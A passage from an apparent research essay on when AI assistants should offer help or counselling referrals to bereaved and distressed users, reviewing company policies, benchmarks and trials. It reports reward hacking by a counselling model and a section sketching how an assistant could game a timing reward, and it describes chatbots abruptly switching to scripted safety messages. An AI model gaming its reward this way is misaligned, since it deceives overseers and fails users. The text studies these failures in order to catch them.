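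Those two duties can require different responses in the same conversation. Supporting the bereaved woman might mean writing her email without mentioning the counsellor. If she wrote that she had taken an overdose, preventing harm would mean telling her how to get emergency help, whether or not she wanted to hear it.

*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes OpenAI's detailed guides to what models should and should not do when someone shows signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the model. Outside mental health experts review the company's definitions. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to interpret ambiguous requests in light of earlier signs of distress, while trying to do so "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". If the woman asks about a sleeping pill dose on Thursday, her message about her father on Monday makes danger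 somewhat more likely, but most people who ask this after a death want to sleep.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), published by Anthropic, uses the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of how rigid instructions can backfire, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The reason, quoted by the Integrity Institute, is that a model trained on that rule might come to see itself as caring more about "bureaucratic box-ticking" than about helping.

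Anthropic's argument is about what a model learns from a rule, but the bereavement trials support the same conclusion, since most bereaved people recover without treatment.

Anthropic requires Claude to always direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if it can say nothing more, according to *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness*. The cost-benefit rule leads to the same exception when the benefit is very large.

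Anthropic also uses a method that doesn't depend on what Claude writes. *Protecting well-being of users* describes a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts. If it detects them, the site shows a banner with ways to reach a trained person through a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The model also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist may see the banner too. A mistaken banner causes fairly little disruption, because the conversation can continue underneath it.

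Both companies' rules deal more with whether to mention help than with when to mention it. The tests above also do not show whether the rules work. The Claude model that advised the synthetic caregivers, Sonnet 4.5, came out four months before the constitution.

Telling someone about help is also different from sending it. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm at the time.

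### How people take a referral they did not request

There is little evidence on how language models affect distressed users, and most of it comes from interviews. PsyPost's *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an emotional sanctuary* reports on a study of people who used chatbots for emotional support. Many valued the chatbots as patient listeners. Some said that when they brought up intense feelings, the chatbot abruptly switched to scripted safety messages, which left them feeling rejected at a vulnerable moment.

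John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described the same switch to Crisis Now. He said that when a user mentions a suicidal crisis, a chatbot usually replies, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". The reporter found that ChatGPT suggested a crisis line when a message mentioned only a crisis, and became more direct when the message included the word "suicidal". Chatbots change quickly, so current ones may respond differently.

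In both accounts, the conversation ends when the referral arrives, so the person may be objecting to that loss rather than to the phone number. An assistant can prevent the loss by naming a service and continuing to talk, but these reports can't show how much of the hurt would remain.

Some people will dislike the suggestion itself. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* found that many participants went to a chatbot with things they were ashamed to tell other people, sometimes including a therapist. One did not want to "burden" loved ones. An assistant that advises this person to talk to a friend is recommending what they came to the chatbot to avoid. If the assistant first asked whether there was anyone they felt able to tell, it would at least learn about the obstacle.

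An assistant can still sometimes mention other people despite that reluctance. Shame can make a referral more valuable, as with the San Francisco patients who were too embarrassed to ask for treatment, even if it also makes someone resent the referral.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same information about a service, then randomly choosing whether the assistant continued the conversation or ended it. It would need to exclude people in immediate danger and follow up everyone else, including those who stopped using the chatbot. The interviews can't do this, because someone who rang the helpline, got what they needed and never went back to the chatbot is unlikely to be included in a study of people who use chatbots for support.

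## Benchmarks and training methods for choosing when to speak

An assistant will learn to wait only if its training rewards waiting. Training on ratings of single replies seldom does this, because the options being rated rarely include staying silent or waiting for a later conversation.

### What preference data leaves out

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single replies, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn, because comparing two long conversations takes far more work than comparing two replies. They generate the longer comparisons automatically. Language models playing the user and the assistant continue part of an existing conversation twice, for up to five turns. In one version, hidden instructions make each of the assistant's replies a little worse, and a reward model learns to prefer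 the other version.

The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated conversations as better when the assistant used the new reward model to choose among its draft replies. Gemini had also generated the training pairs, so its ratings may partly reflect a bias towards its own habits. In addition, the worse conversation in each pair was worse because the assistant was unhelpful or inconsistent, not because it gave good advice two turns early. A developer could adapt the method by having one version give the same advice before asking any questions, but the pairs would still cover minutes rather than days.

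People can rate whole conversations too. In *InterMT* (2025), crowdworkers rate single turns and then the full exchange in conversations that mix text and images, so preference training is no longer limited to isolated replies. The raters are still judging on someone else's behalf, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater's answer may express a stable preference, a weak one that depends on how the question was put, or none at all. A rater asked whether a grieving stranger would want a checklist tonight may well make up an answer on the spot.

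Training over several turns doesn't fix a flawed score either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The score from the reward model kept rising, but the trained model's score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits patterns that raise its score without improving its replies. About 60% of the trained model's replies ended up starting with "Okay", and it tended to combine several questions into one. The problem persisted when the model was trained over several turns with a simulated user.

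### Scoring silence

A test of timing has to include moments when speaking is wrong. Those moments are usually the majority, so plain accuracy is misleading. Suppose three assistants each face 100 moments, of which 10 call for a suggestion. The last three columns of the table show each assistant's total loss, which is the benefit it forgoes by missing wanted suggestions plus the harm it does by making unwanted ones.

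| Assistant | Suggestions (wanted) | Accuracy | F1 | Benefit 10, harm 5 | Benefit 10, harm 40 | Benefit 60, harm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 (0) | 90% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Selective | 20 (8) | 86% | 0.53 | 80 | 500 | 180 |
| Talkative | 40 (10) | 70% | 0.40 | 150 | 1,200 | 150 |

The silent assistant has the highest accuracy although it never helps anyone. F1, which also takes account of missed suggestions, gives it zero. But F1 ranks the selective assistant first no matter how much harm an unwanted suggestion does. When misses and false alarms are weighted by the harm they do, each assistant is best in one column. Silence is the best of these three policies if an unwanted checklist does 40 units of harm, and the talkative assistant is best, despite its 30 false alarms, if the woman would lose 60 units by missing a deadline.

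Recent benchmarks penalize both missed moments and unwanted interruptions. *Omni-Life* (2026) tests assistants that watch and listen to daily life, using 400 videos with 555 moments that require help. Its strictest score requires the right help at the right moment and silence otherwise, which the best of twelve configurations achieved 4.48% of the time. Changes such as adding reminders recovered some missed events but could also produce more unwanted output. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), the Dispider system made fewer unneeded remarks under one condition but had an F1 of only 1.09%. Fu and colleagues report that their decision thresholds produced 22.78% fewer false alarms and an F1 20.14% higher than strong competing methods.

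Timing can also be better or worse within an acceptable period. *FLUID* (2026) opens a window when the user stops speaking or first shows a need, closes it when help would no longer be useful, and gives more or less credit depending on when the assistant speaks. *ProActor* also trains agents on windows of opportunity instead of single correct moments. These windows suit tasks with visible steps. The window for a reminder about a pension deadline closes on a known date, but it is hard to say when the window for mentioning a counsellor opens.

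### PITCH

The best evidence on timing alone comes from PITCH, the benchmark introduced in *When Should AI Chime In?*. It keeps a message fixed and tests only where in a group chat the message belongs.

The researchers recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, to chat by text in groups of two to four. Each group spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning a trip or an event. Participants then reread the transcript and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as how long a train journey takes. A language model removed any phrasing that would reveal where a message belonged. Each member of the group marked the best turn for the message and the range of turns where it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

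The data include 384 messages and 1,091 judgements from 35 conversations. All members of a group chose the same best turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone in the group accepted. A benchmark that allows only one correct turn per message would therefore mark many reasonable choices wrong.

Fifteen models, in 28 configurations, then placed the messages in the transcripts under three conditions. In the live condition, they saw one turn at a time and decided whether to speak, and their first decision to speak was final. In the second condition they could see five turns ahead, and in the third they saw the whole transcript. Paid volunteers from outside the groups also did the live task.

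| Who placed the message | On someone's best turn | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outside volunteers, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models worked live, they spoke too early 46.4% of the time, before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and too late only 1.0% of the time, after every range had ended. The same models chose well when they had the whole transcript, but live they could not tell that a better moment was coming.

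The task makes early errors likely because a model's first yes is final. If a message becomes acceptable after 22 turns, a model with a 2.8% chance of a wrong yes at each of those turns will speak too early about 46% of the time. This may partly explain why the volunteers were also early 39.7% of the time. Rare errors matter in the same way for a real assistant, which can't take back a suggestion once someone has read it.

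The models' reasoning suggests a further cause. In 92.8% of their justifications for speaking, the models cited only the message's relevance, and in 0.14% they considered waiting for a later turn. But these figures cover only the times a model spoke, so they leave out any case where a model considered waiting and then waited.

The volunteers' lead over the models is less certain than the paper's summary implies. The summary compares the volunteers with an average that includes weak models. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, found someone's best turn 32.8% of the time, 4.7 percentage points less often than the volunteers. The paper gives the size of the volunteer sample as 192 placements in one place and 331 in another, and with the smaller number, that gap could easily be due to chance.

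PITCH's larger limitation for an assistant talking to someone in distress is that it hardly tests whether the assistant should speak at all. Participants wrote the messages to be useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgements (4%) were that a message should not appear. A version for bereavement would need many more suggestions that should not appear anywhere in the conversation. The participants also judged the messages in hindsight and never received them live, so their answers can't show whether a well-placed message would have improved the discussion.

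PITCH gives models a choice between speaking and waiting. *Jarvis* (2026), a voice agent for group discussions, can also raise a virtual hand and speak once someone gives permission. On average, participants rated it 3.57 for "not intrusive" when it simply spoke and 4.70 when it raised a hand, but they rated its timing about the same. They always tried the versions in that order, so familiarity may account for some of the difference.

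### Training on simulated users

Real people's judgements of timing are expensive to collect, so Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) mostly used simulated ones in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They drew 1,000 adult profiles from a dataset based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At points in the week, a simulated assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome, why, and how the assistant should have put it. This produced about 100,000 examples, labelled by the kind of preference involved, such as timing or how much the assistant may do without asking.

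The researchers used the examples to train a model small enough to run on a phone. They measured its timing as the share of moments when its choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user found acceptable. The untrained model scored 0.140. Training it only to imitate good responses raised the score to 0.393, and training it to recognise the preferences as well raised it to 0.817.

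The untrained model's score of 0.140 is strangely low for a choice between two options. Unless many of its answers were unusable, an assistant that did the opposite at every moment would have scored 0.860, beating the trained model. The untrained model may have nearly always spoken when users wanted quiet, or stayed silent when they wanted suggestions. The comparison included no assistant that always spoke or always stayed silent, so it is unclear how much of the large improvement required learning when to speak.

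A further step used each user's reactions to adapt the model to them without retraining it. In kinds of activity absent from its training, this raised the timing score by 0.100, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.204) includes zero.

Xuan and colleagues also showed storyboards of everyday situations to 34 people, who more often preferred the personalized assistant and reported more trust and comfort as it adapted, though the storyboards didn't actually interrupt anyone. The simulated weeks covered ordinary activities such as cooking, commuting and work, so they offer little guidance for an assistant that has to respond to a death. Asking a language model to play a grieving user would not show developers when grieving people want help, because its responses would reflect the model's assumptions about that.

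### Diagnosing a problem before speaking

In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make an agent identify a reason to speak before it writes anything. The agent follows a group discussion and looks for one of eight kinds of breakdown, including a forgotten constraint, an argument that keeps repeating, or a plan with no owner or deadline. It stays silent unless it finds one that the group isn't already fixing, in which case it selects a matching routine and writes a short message.

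The test set has 3,244 moments, mostly from software discussions and meetings. Half are labelled for speaking and half for silence. Used as an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4 replied at every moment labelled for silence. With ProACT, it replied at 39.3% of them, and the share of its choices that a judge model considered appropriate rose from 65.2% to 89.6%. At moments labelled for speaking, the quality of its messages rose from 3.49 to 3.99 out of 5.

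The ordinary chatbot could not stay silent, so some of the gain must come from allowing silence rather than from the diagnosis. A fairer comparison would simply tell the chatbot to reply only when needed. The judge also approved most of the chatbot's replies at moments labelled for silence, and 83.5% of ProACT's silences at moments labelled for speaking. Either there was often no single right answer, or the judge accepted nearly anything reasonable.

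If a benchmark has equal numbers of moments when an agent should speak and when it should stay silent, an agent that never speaks can't score well, but false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. If only 10 of every 100 turns called for a message, an agent that replied at 39.3% of the other 90 would send about 35 unneeded messages.

The approach could still suit a bereaved user if the diagnosis is based on a practical problem rather than on sadness. "She has said she doesn't know who to notify" is a specific reason to offer a list, while "She is grieving" would apply to every message she sends that month and so wouldn't help decide when to offer one.

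### Charging for each question

Under the interruption budgets that Zhang and colleagues tested, a judge model sets the attention cost of each question. It rates how easy the question is to read, r, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the answer would be, v, from 0 to 10. The charge is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

With invented ratings, "Would a list of this week's tasks help?" might get r = 18 and v = 8, for a charge of 1.3. "Has someone close to you died?", asked after she has said so, might get r = 20 and v = 0, for a charge of 2. Question value deserves this weight because, when human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, judged value alone predicted which one they found more tiring 73.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the number of words in the questions.

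Telling an agent to ask sparingly cut the total charge by only 16%, far less than a hard limit on questions did. But limits lose useful information. The agents kept most of their task reward partly because they could earn much of it without asking anything. Limits of one, two and three questions preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the extra reward that came from asking.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each planned question against a record of what the user had already said. This lowered the charge by a further 13% and removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike. A grieving user may care more about not having to repeat that her father has died than about how many questions she is asked.

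An agent can receive a low penalty and still have failed to ask questions it should have asked. In a shopping task where customers held back about seven requirements on average, agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31.1% of them. The results also depended on how talkative the simulated customers were. With GPT-6 Astra limited to one question, the check raised task reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what they were asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which kind of customer a newly bereaved person most resembles.

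### Learning from real outcomes

All these methods depend on someone's judgement of a good moment. An argues that mobile health programmes have a better basis for learning, because they can randomize prompts and measure a validated short-term outcome. Gullapalli and colleagues, for example, can check whether a prompt arrived shortly before someone brushed their teeth. Open-ended assistance has no agreed equivalent, so reinforcement learning lacks a trustworthy outcome to optimize. An proposes a benchmark that penalizes interruptions. Tests on 131.5 hours of labelled material showed that its measures can distinguish between policies, but not yet that people would be better off with the highest-scoring ones.

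An is right about the gap, but having an outcome to learn from may not be enough. StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme for depression and anxiety, had one. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed 1,121 of them. One group received tips chosen by a learning algorithm, another received random tips at random times, and a control group received none. Everyone got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Each morning the algorithm used a person's earlier ratings to pick one of six kinds of tip, or none, and one of three time windows.

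Depression scores fell by 3.14 points with the algorithm, 2.50 with random tips and 2.66 with no tips, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Anxiety scores fell by 2.94, 2.10 and 2.18 points, respectively, and those differences came close to statistical significance (p = 0.053). The group that received no tips answered more of the mood questions than either of the other groups.

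Among people with mild symptoms or none, depression scores fell by 1.18 points more with the algorithm than with random tips (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 2.26). The researchers had not planned this analysis and tried several subgroups, so the result needs repeating. They write in the discussion that the algorithm also beat the control group among these people, but in the results section they report a significant difference only from random tips. People with more severe depression, whom such a system would most need to help, showed no sign of benefiting from it.

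The trial doesn't rule out live learning. The algorithm learned about each person separately and had 19 possible choices, so it had roughly three days of evidence for each choice. Pooling data across people might work better. The algorithm also chose the tip and the time together, so even a clear success would not have shown that timing mattered. An assistant that speaks to someone about a death only a few times would have far less data to learn from.

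### How an assistant could game a timing reward

Training pushes a system toward the easiest way to raise its score. If the score penalizes unwelcome suggestions but not missed ones, the easiest way is to never make a suggestion. Adding a penalty for missed suggestions helps only if someone can identify them.

If questions carry no penalty, the assistant does best by asking before everything. This avoids both unwanted advice and missed opportunities, but burdens the user with questions. Limiting the number of messages could lead the assistant to pack several questions into each one, the kind of habit the counselling model's reward encouraged. Zhang and colleagues looked for this when they added the check against earlier answers, and found that their agents had mostly asked less often instead.

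Choosing moments when people comply easily is harder to detect, because each suggestion looks reasonable. StayWell's design made a version of this possible. The mood question came three hours after the tip, so the algorithm's timing of the tip also determined when the person rated their mood. If someone was usually more cheerful in the evening, the algorithm could raise their ratings by sending tips later, even if the tips didn't help. The researchers do not report that this happened. They could have prevented it by asking about mood at a time the algorithm did not control.

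A more general safeguard is to reward the assistant for the difference a suggestion makes, compared with similar moments when the suggestion was randomly withheld. The assistant then gains nothing by picking times when people were going to feel better or say yes anyway. But the outcome still has to be something the user would endorse, unlike time spent in the app.

Baldo and colleagues tried to catch tricks as they appeared during training by having a second model regularly read a sample of replies, look for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and write penalties for them. The counselling model's final score on the outside benchmark was then 3.80 instead of 3.37, although some habits persisted at a low rate. The second model could find these habits because they were visible in the replies. To catch an assistant that approaches people mainly when they are lonely, it would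 have to read each user's history over weeks, including the times when the assistant said nothing.

### Randomizing suggestions to people in distress

Settling most of these questions would require randomizing when a distressed person gets a suggestion. This is defensible only if informed people don't know which option is better. An experiment could randomize whether the assistant names a counsellor tonight or in the next conversation, but not whether it mentions a payment that lapses on Friday. Information about immediate help has to stay out of the experiment altogether.

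The StayWell trial is an example of basic protection in practice. A university ethics board approved the trial, participants consented before it began, and anyone could leave by texting STOP. The system flagged replies that contained words such as "die" or "hurt", and staff reviewed them within 24 hours. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false, some set off by "skills" and "San Diego". The other came from a participant who answered an automated tip by saying they could just die and end their misery. A researcher asked whether they were safe and, when they said yes, gave them the numbers of crisis services.

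A review within 24 hours could come too late for someone in immediate danger, and a word list gives no information about the people it missed. An assistant that can understand a message should respond to danger at once, whichever group the user is in.

Meaningful consent is harder to get. If the assistant asks the woman to join a study at eleven on the night her father died, the request is an unsolicited demand, and she is in no state to weigh it. If she agreed when she opened her account, her father was still alive and she probably wasn't imagining this situation. Accepting a company's general terms is an even weaker form of consent. It would be easier to justify recruiting people as they sign up for a bereavement text service, since they have just decided that they want messages. But they may be more receptive than others, so the results might not apply to someone who only wanted an email.

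A developer that gives every user the same untested rule for suggesting counselling is deciding when grieving people hear about it, and will never learn whether the rule hurt them. That is a good reason to run trials, despite the possible objection that no company should experiment on the bereaved at all. But it doesn't excuse running trials without permission or keeping people in them who want to leave.

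The follow-up would have to last months, because the French condolence letters drew thanks at first and any harm appeared only later. It would also have to include people who quit. StayWell's analysis left out the 54 people who texted STOP, who were the participants most likely to have found the messages unwelcome. Researchers should ask participants in advance for permission to contact them once more if they quit, and an independent group should be able to end the trial if one timing proves harmful.
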